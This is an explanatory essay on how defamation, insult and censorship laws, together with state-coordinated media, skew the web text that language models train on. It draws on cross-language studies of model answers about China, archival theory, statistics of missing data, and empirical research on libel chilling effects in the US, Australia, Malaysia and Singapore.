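# How speech-restrictive laws shape what language models learn about powerful institutions

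## Which laws are at issue, and how do language models learn about institutions?

Speech-restrictive laws punish, block or remove speech about people or institutions, including criticism that is true or at least arguable. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can say about governments, courts and companies from text people have put online. These laws change that text, so they may also change what the models say, even to people outside the country that passed them.

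In a small experiment, a language model's answers about China's leaders and institutions were usually kinder when the questions were in Chinese than when they were in English. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, political questions about China in both languages. They translated each pair of answers into a single language, hid which was which, and had nine research assistants pick the kinder one. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions unrelated to China, which is close to what guessing would give. GPT-3.5 is long retired, but *Model Audit*, a rerun on nine newer models, reports a gap in the same direction for every one.

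That result could have several causes. The Chinese-language web might contain less criticism of Beijing because censors deleted it, because writers kept it to themselves, or because people who write in Chinese think better of China on average. The developer's choices might also have different effects in different languages. Telling these causes apart requires attention to which laws apply and where each one affects the text.

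### What the laws do to text

ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, uses "defamation law" for any law that protects people's reputation or feelings, and notes that every country has one under some name. A false accusation of theft can destroy a shopkeeper's livelihood, and defamation law can let her sue over it. ARTICLE 19 says a good defamation law protects people against damaging false statements of fact, and accepts that the resulting interference with speech will be justified in many cases. Privacy law has a similar justification, since few people would want their medical history online for the sake of a complete record. Keeping libels out also improves the corpus, the body of text on which a model trains, so when a law keeps text out, the model has not necessarily lost anything true.

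Criminal defamation laws punish harm to reputation with a fine or prison, whereas a private claim can only lead to damages. UNESCO's *World Trends in Freedom of Expression and Media Development* (2025) reports that 160 member states still have such laws. The figure comes from the previous edition, so it is a few years old, and it covers statutes but not prosecutions. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, repeats the figure and adds that in many places nobody actively enforces these laws. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure a given writer feels. For its own tests, the Board grouped countries by enforcement. It classed Thailand, Cambodia, Saudi Arabia, China and Turkey as restrictive, while a country that had a law against criticising authority could still be classed as permissive if there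 was little or no evidence of the law being used.

Writers can also be punished for accurate statements. Japan's Penal Code, for example, punishes factual claims that damage someone's reputation, whether or not they are true, with an exception for true statements made in the public interest. Truth is often irrelevant under insult laws, such as those against *lèse-majesté* (insulting a monarch) and *desacato* (disrespect towards public authorities). Mockery is neither true nor false, so a writer cannot defend it by proving it true.

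Laws that restrict speech can have a chilling effect, in which people withhold lawful speech because they expect legal trouble. Fear of prosecution can keep many more articles off the web than a prosecution removes, and articles that were never published leave no deleted pages to count.

Civil suits can have the same effect without any criminal law. Lawyers call the abusive kind SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). ARTICLE 19's *New global report* lists politicians, officials, wealthy businesspeople and big companies as the typical claimants. They do not need to win, since the expense and lost months are enough to deter critics. UNESCO cites a European coalition's count of 166 such cases documented in 2023. These suits extend the problem beyond governments and into countries with a fairly free press. UNESCO also describes cases in which powerful people brought accusations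 unrelated to speech, such as extortion, tax evasion or money laundering, against journalists who were investigating them for those same crimes. The Council of Europe's *Preventing abuse of law* cites interviews in which 23% of journalists reported judicial intimidation, under laws ranging from defamation to counter-terrorism.

State censorship includes deletion and blocking, but a government that controls the press can also produce its own text. Waight and colleagues stress that the two work together, with censorship removing critical text and coordination adding large amounts of official text. They call this official text state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or curated, wherever it ends up. In China, the Communist Party's Publicity Department issues scripts that both party and commercial newspapers print. A reader in Beijing may well recognise the tone,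 but a copy on an unrelated website carries no label to show where it came from.

A takedown is the removal of published material after a legal order, a demand or a threat. According to UNESCO, several governments now send more takedown notices to social media platforms, and some of these notices protect legitimate interests while others fall below international standards. Officials also pressure companies informally, outside any legal procedure. Takedowns, geo-blocking and delisting affect training data differently. A deleted page is gone unless someone copied it in time. Geo-blocking hides a page only from visitors in one country, so software that connects from abroad can still reach it. Delisting removes a page from search results but leaves it at its old address, although fewer people will find it, quote it or link to it.

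### From web page to answer

Training starts with a web crawl, in which software follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, one of the largest sources of training text, held over 250 billion pages from 17 years of crawling by February 2024, according to Waight and colleagues. Raw crawls are full of adverts, duplicates and junk, so developers filter them. CulturaX, an open dataset of cleaned and de-duplicated Common Crawl material, contains 6.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A tidy, grammatical government press release should pass such filters easily.

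Pretraining comes next, and it is by far the largest stage. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make this quantity smaller:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t, and the sum runs over the training text. Each document adds its own terms, whether or not its sentences are true. A phrase that a thousand websites reprint in different articles adds its terms a thousand times. An article that its author was too afraid to write adds none, and nothing in the formula accounts for its absence.

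A model's answer also tends to draw more heavily on training text in the user's language. Waight and colleagues argue this for Chinese, and it is why they compared languages. English text about China comes largely from outside the reach of Chinese censors.

After pretraining, a model only continues text. In post-training, developers train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, which teaches it how to answer questions and which ones to decline. The Oversight Board lists more layers, including standing instructions and automatic filters that run while the model is in use. All of these layers can affect a model's answers even when nothing is missing from the web. For example, a developer could train a model never to mock a king even if no page mocking him had been removed from the training data.

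Many chatbots also search the web when they answer, so blocking and delisting can affect their answers directly, without another round of training. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 false pro-China claims for the news-rating company NewsGuard. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the different sources and systems that the chatbots rely on in each language. It is hard to tell from such a test what a model learned in training and what it found by searching.

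### What counts as a model's belief

Here, a model's "belief" means only what it asserts or assumes consistently across wordings and languages, which can be tested. To test whether a model believes that a certain country's courts are independent of its president, a tester can ask outright, ask the reverse, and ask for a textbook paragraph that has to take a position on it in passing. The tester then repeats each request in several languages, and several times in each language because answers vary from run to run. If the answers agree, the model has a belief in this sense. If they split by language, as GPT-3.5's answers about China tended to, the model has no settled belief on the point, and the tester should report the answer in each language.

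Refusals should be reported separately, partly because they can distort favourability scores. Studies of this kind usually measure favourability, or how positively an answer portrays an institution, by having a judge compare two answers. In the original protocol of Waight and colleagues, the judge treated a refusal like any other answer, and it typically lost. A model that declined to discuss a leader in English and said something bland in Chinese would then score as more favourable in Chinese. *Model Audit* drops every question that a model refused in either language. This is a substantial correction, since Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the prompts in at least one language and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5%. A two-language comparison can still miss a slant that a model shows in both languages. The DeepSeek model's gap between the two is small because its English answers are already strongly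 favourable to China.

The Oversight Board's results show that a model can refuse to criticise a government without favouring it. The Board asked ten models, in English, for protest flyers and satirical verse about leaders and governments. They refused 34% of the time for the restrictive countries and 14% for the permissive ones. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions instead, refusal rates did not differ significantly between the two groups, and the models that answered more often favoured supporting the permissive governments. Where models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, they often cited danger or legal risk and showed no sign of warmth towards the people in charge. A model's refusal to write a flyer against the King of Thailand is therefore very little evidence that it thinks well of him. Gemini 3 Pro cited lèse-majesté laws in one such refusal, but the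 Board warns that explanations of this kind are unreliable guides to what caused the behaviour.

### Four links, and three places they can lead

*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the researchers behind the China experiment, makes the general argument that if a country forbids its press to criticise the government, the training text may contain less criticism, and the models' answers change accordingly. This argument combines four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

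1. **Law to writing.** People write less about the institutions that the law protects, or write more softly. This fails where nobody enforces the law, or where exiles and foreign correspondents publish the story anyway.
2. **Writing to what survives online.** Censors, courts and nervous publishers remove part of what did appear. This fails where copies sit on servers beyond their reach.
3. **Surviving text to corpus.** Crawlers and filters pick up some of what remains. Paywalls matter here as much as any law. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets often leave their articles free to read, while major independent papers are suing to keep theirs out of training data. A corpus can lean towards the official version with no further help from a censor.
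4. **Corpus to answers.** The model reproduces the balance of what it read. This fails if post-training overrides that balance, or if text in other languages makes up for it.

A government can also bypass this sequence by regulating the developer, as China does. The China Media Project (2025), a group that studies Chinese media, may have found an example. It asked a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whether negative foreign opinion of China was a national security risk, three times each in English, Chinese and Danish. The Chinese and Danish answers were full and fairly informative, while the English ones repeated the official line. If censored Chinese text were the only cause, we would expect roughly the opposite. A deliberate choice therefore seems the better explanation, though nine answers to one question are too few to be sure.

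If all four links hold, a model may end up ignorant of a powerful institution, tilted towards it, or tilted against it. Ignorance is the simplest outcome. The training data contains too little about a provincial court or a state-owned mine to support a useful answer, so the model's answers either acknowledge the gap or offer generalities. The model may tilt towards the institution because most of the surviving text is official. But if local journalists fall silent and the remaining accounts come from exiles and foreign human rights reports, the training data may cover only a ministry's scandals and not its ordinary work, which would tilt the model against it. "Tilt" here means a departure from the answer that a complete record would support. Nobody has that record, so researchers compare against English instead, and English text has slants of its own.

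## When does a gap in the record mislead?

A gap in the record does little harm when what is missing resembles what remains. If a flood destroyed one in ten back issues of a newspaper, the rest would still give a fair idea of how often ministers resigned in disgrace. But if ministers' staff removed the same number of issues, choosing the ones about resignations, the rest would make resignations look rarer than they were, and a reader might never suspect it. Speech-restrictive laws are more like the staff than the flood, because they mostly threaten people who criticise rather than people who praise.

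### Where silence enters

Archivists call an absence an archival silence when it comes from power or record-keeping rather than a lack of events. The Society of American Archivists' entry on *archival silence* quotes a looser description that covers gaps, omissions and distortions. In *Archival Silences*, Moss and Thomas ask whether "silence" is too gentle a word for records that somebody destroyed or hid.

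In *Silencing the past* (2015, first published in 1995), the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot names four moments at which silence enters history: the making of sources, the making of archives, the making of narratives, and the making of history "in the final instance". Suppose police beat a man in a provincial town. If a witness writes it down, there is a source. A library or website may or may not keep the account, and a historian who later writes about the police may or may not use it. Finally, the public may come to regard the beating as a turning point, or may forget it.

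Speech-restrictive laws act mainly on the first two of Trouillot's moments, when people write accounts and when others keep them. A model's answer belongs to the third, because it selects from what survived and makes a narrative of it. If people repeat the model's version until it becomes the usual one, that corresponds to the fourth. Trouillot warns that the moments overlap and are only tools for thinking. A journalist who expects a takedown may never write the article, so pressure on what gets kept also reduces what gets written.

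Trouillot separates the moments when silences arise because silences that arise differently need different remedies. One chapter of his book tells the story of a former slave, forgotten by historians, who became a colonel in the Haitian Revolution. The evidence was already in the material Trouillot studied, and he only had to rearrange it. His chapter on how Western historians neglected the revolution as a whole presents no new facts, but compares what they wrote with the attitudes of the time to show that contemporaries could hardly conceive of such a revolution.

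Similarly, if reports of the beating are in a language model's corpus but the model rarely mentions them, a more specific question may bring them out, but no question can recover an account that the witness was too frightened to write. *Unsilencing Colonial Archives via Automated Entity Recognition* (2022) applies Trouillot's scheme to digitised colonial archives, using software that picks out names in text. Such software can find people whom a catalogue left out, but only if their names appear in the documents.

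In *Of Things Said and Unsaid*, the archivist Carter describes how powerful people silence others, most bluntly by threatening or gagging them. Other people speak but lack the standing to make anyone treat their words as a record. Some groups choose silence, for instance by refusing to give their papers to a state archive, and Carter argues that archivists should respect that choice. He thinks they should oppose silences that the powerful create to hide wrongdoing, but admits that the two kinds of silence can be hard to tell apart.

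Carter also points out that repression produces records. Prisons, asylums and residential schools kept files on people who left few other traces, and historians can read those files "against the grain", looking for what officials did not mean to reveal. Modern equivalents would include a judgment convicting someone of insulting a king, or a published takedown notice. Each is evidence that someone made a particular criticism, even if the criticism itself is lost. This method works only if some trace survives. Carter asks who will notice a silence so complete that nobody remembers there was anything to look for, and says there is no easy answer.

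### When silence is evidence

People reason from silence all the time, often correctly. A football fan who has read nothing about a star player's transfer can fairly conclude that it has not happened. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that this reasoning is legitimate, and that the textbook examples of it as a fallacy are merely weak arguments.

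The less likely evidence of something was to turn up, the less a gap in the record suggests that it never happened. Historians have long accepted silence as evidence only in narrow cases, such as when a writer set out to list every instance of something and could have known them all. If a Roman register of the Empire's provinces omits a province, that is good evidence that the province did not exist at the time. But a lack of recorded complaints from peasants is poor evidence that officials treated them well, since peasants could seldom write and officials had no reason to write for them.

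Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, puts this into numbers for archaeology. Suppose a team digs at a site and finds nothing from a certain period. The strength of the case that nobody lived there is the probability of finding nothing if the site was empty, divided by the probability of finding nothing if it was inhabited:

R = (1 − αq) / (1 − αp)

Here p is the chance that inhabitants left a trace, q is the chance that a stray trace ended up there even if nobody lived there, and α is the chance that the team finds a trace if there is one. An R of 1 means that finding no trace is worthless as evidence. People who settle somewhere leave masses of broken pottery, so Wallach sets p at 1. With q at 0.1, a careful dig that finds 80% of traces gives an R of nearly 5. Fossil hunters might find 10%, which gives an R of about 1.1.

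Finding nothing can be informative when the search was good. In the early 1930s, Judith Marquet-Krause excavated Et-Tell, which scholars generally took to be the biblical city of Ai, and reported no remains from the Middle or Late Bronze Age. This persuaded many of her contemporaries that the conquest of Ai in the Book of Joshua had not happened.

Written history is usually closer to the fossil case. Wallach, citing the historian David Henige, notes that we learn of an event only if someone witnesses it and records it, the record survives, and someone later finds and understands it. If each of those five steps succeeded 80% of the time, we would know of only about a third of events.

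The same formula applies to the press. In an invented example, a serious scandal at a ministry has a 90% chance of reaching readers in a free country and a 20% chance in a restrictive one, and nobody publishes false scandals. A reader who starts undecided about both ministries hears of no scandal at either. In the free country R is 10, so the reader should be about 91% sure there was no scandal. In the restrictive country R is 1.25, so the reader should be only about 56% sure. A reader who is 91% sure about the restrictive country's ministry is too confident, even though every article that reader saw was true.

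Under the formula, silence is evidence of guilt (R below 1) only if a guilty ministry attracts fewer reports than an innocent one. That would take very effective suppression and a supply of false accusations against innocent ministries. Otherwise, silence is weak evidence of innocence or no evidence either way, so "They must be hiding something" is a bad inference from silence alone. A record that someone deleted an article is different from silence, because the deletion left a trace.

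Archaeologists also often dismiss one or two odd finds as strays, as when a single camel bone turned up in a layer too early for domesticated camels. It would be risky to dismiss a lone report of misconduct from a country that jails reporters in the same way. The report may be made up, but it may also be the only one of dozens of possible accounts whose author risked publishing it.

### Missing not at random

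Statisticians have more exact terms for this, which go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Data are missing at random if the chance that an item is missing depends only on things the analyst can see. Suppose rural courts publish fewer judgments than urban ones, but the unpublished judgments in each group resemble the published ones. An analyst who knows which courts are rural can give the published rural judgments more weight and recover the right average. Data are missing not at random if the chance that an item is missing depends on its content even after the analyst has allowed for everything visible.

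In symbols, let R = 1 if a report is present (this R is unrelated to Wallach's ratio), let Y be what it says or would have said, and let X be what the analyst can see, such as the ministry and the year. Data are missing at random if

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

and missing not at random if the two sides differ. The flood in the newspaper archive satisfies the equation. A law that people use against critical articles and not against flattering ones breaks it, unless nobody takes any notice of the law. How much such laws reduce critical reporting in practice is a matter for measurement.

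Gaps are also harder to measure in a corpus than in a typical survey, where the analyst can at least count the questions that people refused to answer.

### Two ministries

In an invented example, two ministries, one in a free country and one in a restrictive country, each commit 100 acts of misconduct and have 900 ordinary dealings with the public, so misconduct is 10% of what each one does. In each country, the press reports 450 of the ordinary dealings. The press in the free country reports 60 of the acts of misconduct. In the restrictive country, journalists report 15, and the state publishes 600 favourable articles of its own.

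| Corpus | Reports of misconduct | Other articles | Misconduct as a share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free country | 60 | 450 | 11.8% |
| Restrictive country | 15 | 450 | 3.2% |
| Restrictive country, with state articles | 15 | 1,050 | 1.4% |

Even the free country's figure is slightly too high, because its journalists find misconduct more newsworthy than routine business. The restrictive country's figure is far too low, because suppression lowers it to 3.2% and the state's articles then dilute it to 1.4%. Someone who could recognise the state's articles could remove them and get back to 3.2%, but the 85 acts that were never reported would still be missing.

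Even a careful reader of the restrictive country's press cannot tell from the 15 reports alone how much misconduct occurred. The coverage could be identical whether the ministry committed 100 acts of misconduct and kept 85 quiet, or committed 15 and had all of them reported. With 900 ordinary dealings in both cases, misconduct makes up 10% of the ministry's conduct in the first case and 1.6% in the second.

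More text of the same kind would not show whether misconduct is uncommon or just underreported. Suppose misconduct happens at an average rate of λ acts a year, and each act has an independent chance p of appearing in print. Under the Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts, the number of reports each year varies around an average of λ × p. A rate of 100 acts with a 15% chance of being reported and a rate of 15 acts with a 100% chance both give an average of 15 reports, with the same year-to-year variation. A century of newspapers would give the reader a very precise estimate of λ × p, but no way to separate λ from p.

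This matters for a language model because pretraining rewards it for predicting text. A model that perfectly predicted the restrictive country's newspapers would have learned how often people there write about misconduct rather than how often it occurs. A larger model trained for longer on the same newspapers would estimate the frequency of such writing more accurately, but not the frequency of misconduct.

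A reader can correct for the gap by estimating p, the share of misconduct that reaches print, from another source. A reader who knew that p was 15% could divide the 15 reported acts by 0.15 and get the correct total of 100. But the result is sensitive to the estimate. An estimate of 10% would give 150 acts, and an estimate of 20% would give 75. Independent lists of the same events can sometimes help, because their overlap indicates how many events they all missed. A real corpus may also describe a country's defamation laws and the journalists it has jailed, and a model could in principle use that information to adjust its answer. However, the pretraining objective doesn't require it to do so when someone asks about the ministry.

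Occasionally an accident reveals how complete an archive is. North Korea has had its own web domain, .kp, since 2007, but outsiders knew little about the sites on it until 2016, when a misconfigured North Korean server exposed a list of 28 of them. Ben-David and Amram found in *The Internet Archive and the socio-technical construction of historical facts* that the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, already held copies of most .kp sites, some from as early as 2010. Before the leak, no one could have shown that its coverage was this good.

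They then asked how the archive had learned of those addresses. Their account in Talking Humanities (2017) describes a complicated process of contributing sources, partly social and partly technical, behind what looks to a visitor like a plain snapshot. A site missing from such an archive may never have existed, or nobody may have put it forward for capture.

### The bias can run the other way

Although the ministry in the restrictive country has so far looked better than it should, foreign and exile reporting could make it look worse than it should, even if every report is accurate. A correspondent with space for a few stories a year from a distant capital probably won't write one about a licensing office that issues licences on time, and an exile group that exists to document torture has even less reason to write about it.

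In the same invented example, suppose foreign and exile writers publish 18 reports in English about the ministry in the restrictive country, 12 on misconduct and 6 on ordinary business. Misconduct is 67% of the English text, compared with 1.4% of the text in the national language and 10% of what the ministry does. A model that closely followed the text in each language would overstate misconduct in English and understate it in the national language. A gap like the one Waight and colleagues found between Chinese and English answers therefore does not show which answer is closer to the truth.

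Pooling the text in both languages would not fix this. If the foreign reports cover different acts from the domestic ones, the combined text has 27 reports of misconduct among 1,083 articles, or 2.5%. That share depends on how much text each side publishes, so the state can always lower it by publishing more.

Free countries have a version of the same problem, because gradual good news gets little coverage. In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg describes telling a friend that extreme poverty in the world had fallen greatly over two decades. The friend flatly denied it, saying he would have heard about it. The football fan reasoned in much the same way, but the press follows transfers closely and had paid relatively little attention to the fall in poverty. Someone who has read only about a foreign court's worst rulings may make the same mistake about its ordinary ones.

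### Where the comparison with archives fails

In *Lessons from Archives* (2019), Jo and Gebru made an early case that people who collect machine-learning data could learn from archivists' long debates about what to gather, how to describe it and whom to include. Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024), in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, treat pretraining datasets as informal archives. Dataset builders use automatic filters to decide what to keep, much as archivists appraise documents, but they mostly want better model performance and seldom explain their choices. A training dataset can hold the only surviving copy of a page that its owner later changed or took down.

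The comparison holds for selection but not for provenance, the archivists' term for where a record came from and who created it. Archivists keep each body's papers together and note their origin, so a historian who opens a ministry's file knows that the ministry wrote it and can discount it accordingly. Brooks, who writes on historical method for the Warring States Project, says historians should do so because officials do not criticise their superiors in reports and may record a rout as a victory. He argues that the more official a text is, the less a historian should trust it as a source of information.

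Desai and colleagues found that most pretraining datasets have little or no information of this kind. Training then mixes the text further, so the model's weights carry the combined influence of the ministry's press releases, the newspapers that reprinted them and the exile who disputed them. An answer generated from those weights comes with no source document for a reader to check. A model may have learned that a certain style belongs to official statements, and may say so if asked, but it cannot reliably trace a particular sentence to the documents behind it. *Memory Without Origin* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, warns that when archives hand over material for training without first setting conditions on provenance, the predictable result is knowledge that circulates without a traceable origin, which archivists see it as their job to prevent.

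A historian who finds the same press release in forty newspapers treats it as one statement, but in pretraining each copy that remains after filtering gives the statement more weight.

The most important difference between searching an archive and asking a language model may be that the model's answer can hide a gap in the record. A researcher who asks an archive for complaints against a provincial court and gets an empty folder learns at least that the folder is empty. A language model asked the same question can still write a fluent paragraph, based on text it was trained on about courts in general or about that country's better-known ones. The reader then doesn't see the gap and can't apply the methods historians have developed for interpreting gaps.

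Some systems avoid part of this by looking things up. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history* describes assistants that the public can use to explore the archives of the European Parliament and the National Library of Luxembourg. They combine an existing language model with a search of the archive's index, so a user can go back to the records behind an answer and see who wrote them. The user can also see when a search finds nothing, provided that the designers let the assistant report this and don't have it answer from memory instead. But the user still has to judge whether the archive would have held the complaint if someone had made one.

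## Do defamation and insult laws reduce reporting on the powerful?

Defamation and insult laws probably do reduce reporting on the powerful, but the size of the effect seems to depend on whether journalists have the support of independent courts and opposition politicians. The strongest evidence comes from Mexico, where newspapers in states with harsher defamation laws covered corruption less. But a study of developing countries found no clear fall in corruption coverage after governments passed restrictive press laws. Understanding how a law against falsehood can keep a true story out of a newspaper helps explain how both results could be right.

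### Why an editor drops a true story

Youn (2013), writing about American law, describes the chilling effect as indirect. Legislators usually aim libel laws at false statements, and deterring true ones is a side effect. Youn cites the classic analysis of the idea, Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978), which treats uncertainty as central.

Suppose an editor has a true story that a mayor steered city contracts to his brother, but can't be sure of proving it because a source may refuse to testify or a judge may distrust a leaked document. Kenyon (2010) explains in *Investigating Chilling Effects* that in countries that follow the English tradition, the mayor only has to prove that the paper published the story, that readers would recognise him in it, and that it would lower his reputation. The court presumes harm, and the paper then has to prove a defence, such as truth.

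Defending the case also costs money, even if the newspaper wins. The legal scholar Andrew Scott, whose work features in LSE's *Reforming England's libel law*, considers the cost of proceedings the central problem with English libel law. Renas, Hartmann and Walker, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Chilling Effect*, quote Justice William Brennan in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the US Supreme Court's 1964 libel ruling. Brennan wrote that people may hold back true criticism of officials because they doubt they could prove it in court or fear the expense of trying.

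A simple inequality captures the editor's decision. The paper publishes if

B > s × (C + qD)

Here B is the paper's gain from the story, s is the chance that the mayor sues, C is the cost of a defence, q is the chance that the paper loses although the story is true, and D is the penalty if it loses. In an invented example, the story is worth $10,000 to the paper, the chance of a suit is 30%, a defence costs $100,000, and the paper has a 20% chance of losing and paying another $150,000. The right-hand side is then $39,000, so the editor drops the story. If courts never made mistakes, the right-hand side would still be $30,000, more than the story is worth. With the 20% chance of losing, the paper would publish only if the chance of a suit fell below about 8%.

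B covers only what the newspaper gains, so it excludes the millions that residents might save if the contracts came to light. Criminal law raises D by an amount that is hard to express in dollars, because the penalty may be prison.

Editors can also publish a weaker version. In *Aliados estratégicos y los límites de la censura*, a study of the Mexican press, Salazar Rebolledo (2019) lists softening the tone and leaving out risky details as ways journalists censor themselves. The article about the contracts might still appear, but without the mayor's name. A language model trained on it would learn that the city has a problem with contracts, but not who caused it.

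Fear of punishment may not fully explain chilling effects. In *Understanding Chilling Effects*, Penney (2022) distinguishes fear of legal harm from fear of privacy harm and argues that theories based on deterrence are too narrow. He proposes that chilling effects come partly from social conformity. If so, these laws may add conventional, deferential writing to the record as well as remove criticism. Penney's best-known empirical study examined Wikipedia use after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, so it is evidence about people who feared being watched, not about defamation law.

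### Suing as a warning to others

The chance of a suit depends partly on the subject's reputation for suing, which a powerful person can build on purpose. Acheson and Wohlschlegel model this in *Libel Bullies, Defamation Victims and Litigation Incentives* as a game with two rounds. In each round, a public figure chooses whether to do something wrong. A journalist always finds evidence of wrongdoing if she did, and sometimes finds it even if she didn't. The journalist then decides whether to publish, and the public figure decides whether to sue.

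In the model, some public figures always gain from suing and others always lose, but journalists can't tell which kind they face. The journalist in the second round can see what happened in the first. A figure who loses money by suing may therefore sue the first journalist anyway, so that the second will think she always sues. Journalists in the model decide whether to publish based more on whether they expect the figure to sue than on whether the story is true.

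Acheson and Wohlschlegel assume in their model that being sued costs a journalist more than a story is worth, even if the story is true. The model therefore shows how a chilling effect would work under that assumption, but it cannot show that one exists. They also acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that journalists treat litigious people more gently. Most of the evidence is indirect or anecdotal.

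Robert Maxwell, who owned Britain's Mirror newspapers, did poorly in court, but his threats to sue still suppressed critical coverage. The British press did not expose his serious financial crimes until after his death. Acheson and Wohlschlegel also mention anecdotes about the cyclist Lance Armstrong, whose legal tactics helped hide his wrongdoing, and about McDonald's and the Church of Scientology, which used libel law against critics.

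*The Press and Libel Before New York Times v. Sullivan* (Barbas, 2021) describes how Southern officials brought several libel suits against the *New York Times* in the hope of stopping sympathetic coverage of the civil rights movement. The Supreme Court responded in *Sullivan* by requiring officials to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

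In Singapore, defamation suits bankrupted 11 opposition politicians in the 20 years to 1993, which made them ineligible to sit in parliament. Kenyon cites the legal scholar Tey Tsun Hang, who found that no leader of the governing party had ever lost a defamation case against an opposition leader in the country's courts. An editor there who judged by past cases would have estimated a high chance of losing.

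Repealing criminal defamation laws doesn't necessarily remove the legal threat to journalists. Mexico repealed its federal offences in 2007, but many states kept their own, and civil law still lets people sue for "moral damage", which covers harm to feelings, honour and reputation. *Female politicians use meritless lawsuits to censor journalists in Mexico, lawyer says* (Committee to Protect Journalists, 2025) describes a newer threat from electoral authorities. In May 2025 the electoral institute of the state of Tamaulipas ordered the investigative journalist Héctor de Mauleón to take down a column that mentioned corruption allegations against a relative of a candidate in a judicial election. It also ordered him not to publish articles linking the candidate to crime. In the *New York Times* report *Mexico's Laws Have a New Target*, Mega and Villegas (2026) found that politicians and officials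 across the country were using its laws to intimidate critics and the media into censoring themselves.

### What editors and journalists report

Cases like these show that people try to silence critics and sometimes succeed, but not how much reporting is lost overall. Justice Byron White made this objection in 1974, when the Supreme Court extended some protection to the press in suits by private citizens. He did not find it credible that such suits were stopping newspapers from printing the truth, and said he knew of "no hard facts" to support the idea.

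Legislators have also acted on the idea that defamation law chills speech, without much measurement of the effect. Jones writes in *The Defamation Act 2013* that this concern was a main reason for the English law of that name. Lord Lester, who introduced an earlier bill, spoke of a severe effect on newspapers, campaign groups and scientists. He may well have been right, but people who face lawsuits have an interest in saying that lawsuits are harmful.

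Renas and colleagues tried to supply some of White's missing facts. In early 1986 they sent a questionnaire to the managing editors of all 1,688 daily newspapers in a standard US directory. The questionnaire described four items about public officials, such as a report of a council meeting at which someone calls the mayor a slumlord. Editors rated their willingness to publish each item from 0 to 10 under three legal rules. Under actual malice, the official has to prove that the paper lied or was reckless. Under negligence, the official only has to prove that the paper was careless. Under strict liability, the paper pays for a false and damaging statement however careful it was.

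When the rule changed from actual malice to negligence, between 23% and 34% of editors became less willing to publish, depending on the item. When it changed to strict liability, between 36% and 50% did. In three of the four cases, editors who had been undecided shifted the most, as the inequality would predict. An editor who is sure a story is worth printing has a large B, so a small increase in risk doesn't change the decision.

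These figures count an editor who moved from 9 to 8 as chilled, so they overstate how many stories would go unpublished. Only 206 editors gave usable replies, about 12% of the total, and they were predicting their behaviour under a law they did not face. Renas and colleagues recognised that frightened editors might exaggerate. They also met editors who insisted that libel law never affected their decisions, and thought the two biases would partly cancel out. Their method has the advantage of changing only the law while keeping the story the same, which never happens in real newsrooms.

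*Australia Is Uniquely Bad for Defamation*, published by Rabbit Hole, cites a 2021 poll by the Australian journalists' union in which more than 88% of respondents said defamation law made reporting harder. Nearly a third said they had lost a story in the previous 12 months because of fears of a defamation action, and almost 8% had received a writ in the previous two years. If those answers are accurate, newsrooms dropped stories far more often than anyone sued over them, so a count of court cases would miss most of the effect. But the journalists most annoyed by the law may have been the most likely to answer.

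Quantitative evidence is also scarce for other speech laws. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a study of Hong Kong's national security law, notes that very little large-scale research examines how self-censorship changes political speech online, and that media reports about it often rely on anecdotes.

### Newspapers under different libel laws

*Defamation law's chilling effect* (Dent and Kenyon, 2004) compared more than 1,400 articles from Australian and American newspapers, which avoids relying on journalists' own accounts. American law puts much heavier burdens on people who sue for defamation than Australian law does. The American articles contained apparently defamatory allegations at nearly three times the Australian rate, and Australian papers seemed especially reluctant to make allegations about companies.

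This research counts a statement as defamatory if it would lower someone's reputation, whether or not it is true. Most criticism of an identifiable person meets that test, so the test is a useful measure of how critical a newspaper is. But because the test includes false statements, some of the allegations missing from Australian newspapers could be false. The American sample also contained much more extreme commentary, so some of the difference may be abuse of little value to readers.

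America also differs from Australia in many ways besides libel law. Kenyon's later study shows how much such differences can matter, because it compares Australia, Malaysia and Singapore, which all inherited their defamation law from England. He and a colleague examined 2,617 news items, opinion pieces and letters from two weeks in March 2007, drawn from two newspapers in each country and from *Malaysiakini*, an independent Malaysian news site.

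| Source | Items with a defamatory allegation | Politicians and parties among domestic targets |
|---|---|---|
| Australian newspapers | 29% | 183 of 388 (47%) |
| Malaysian newspapers | 17% | 28 of 113 (25%) |
| *Malaysiakini* | 27% | 48 of 116 (41%) |
| Singaporean newspapers | 19% | 3 of 74 (4%) |

The Singaporean papers published plenty of criticism, but very little of it was aimed at politicians. Almost half of their domestic targets were private individuals, and about a quarter were public bodies and officials. The three allegations against politicians were general political criticism, and none concerned corruption, crime or the use of public money. Training data drawn from these papers would contain complaints about government departments but hardly any about the people who ran the government.

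*Malaysiakini* came close to the Australian figures under the same defamation law as the Malaysian newspapers, so something else must explain the difference between them. Companies linked to the ruling parties owned both newspapers, while *Malaysiakini* was independent and, as a website, did not need a newspaper licence. Kenyon thinks the most important factor may be the strength of civil society and political opposition, which would also help explain why Malaysia had such a site and Singapore did not. He concludes that defamation law probably affects what people publish in these countries, but may well not be the main influence.

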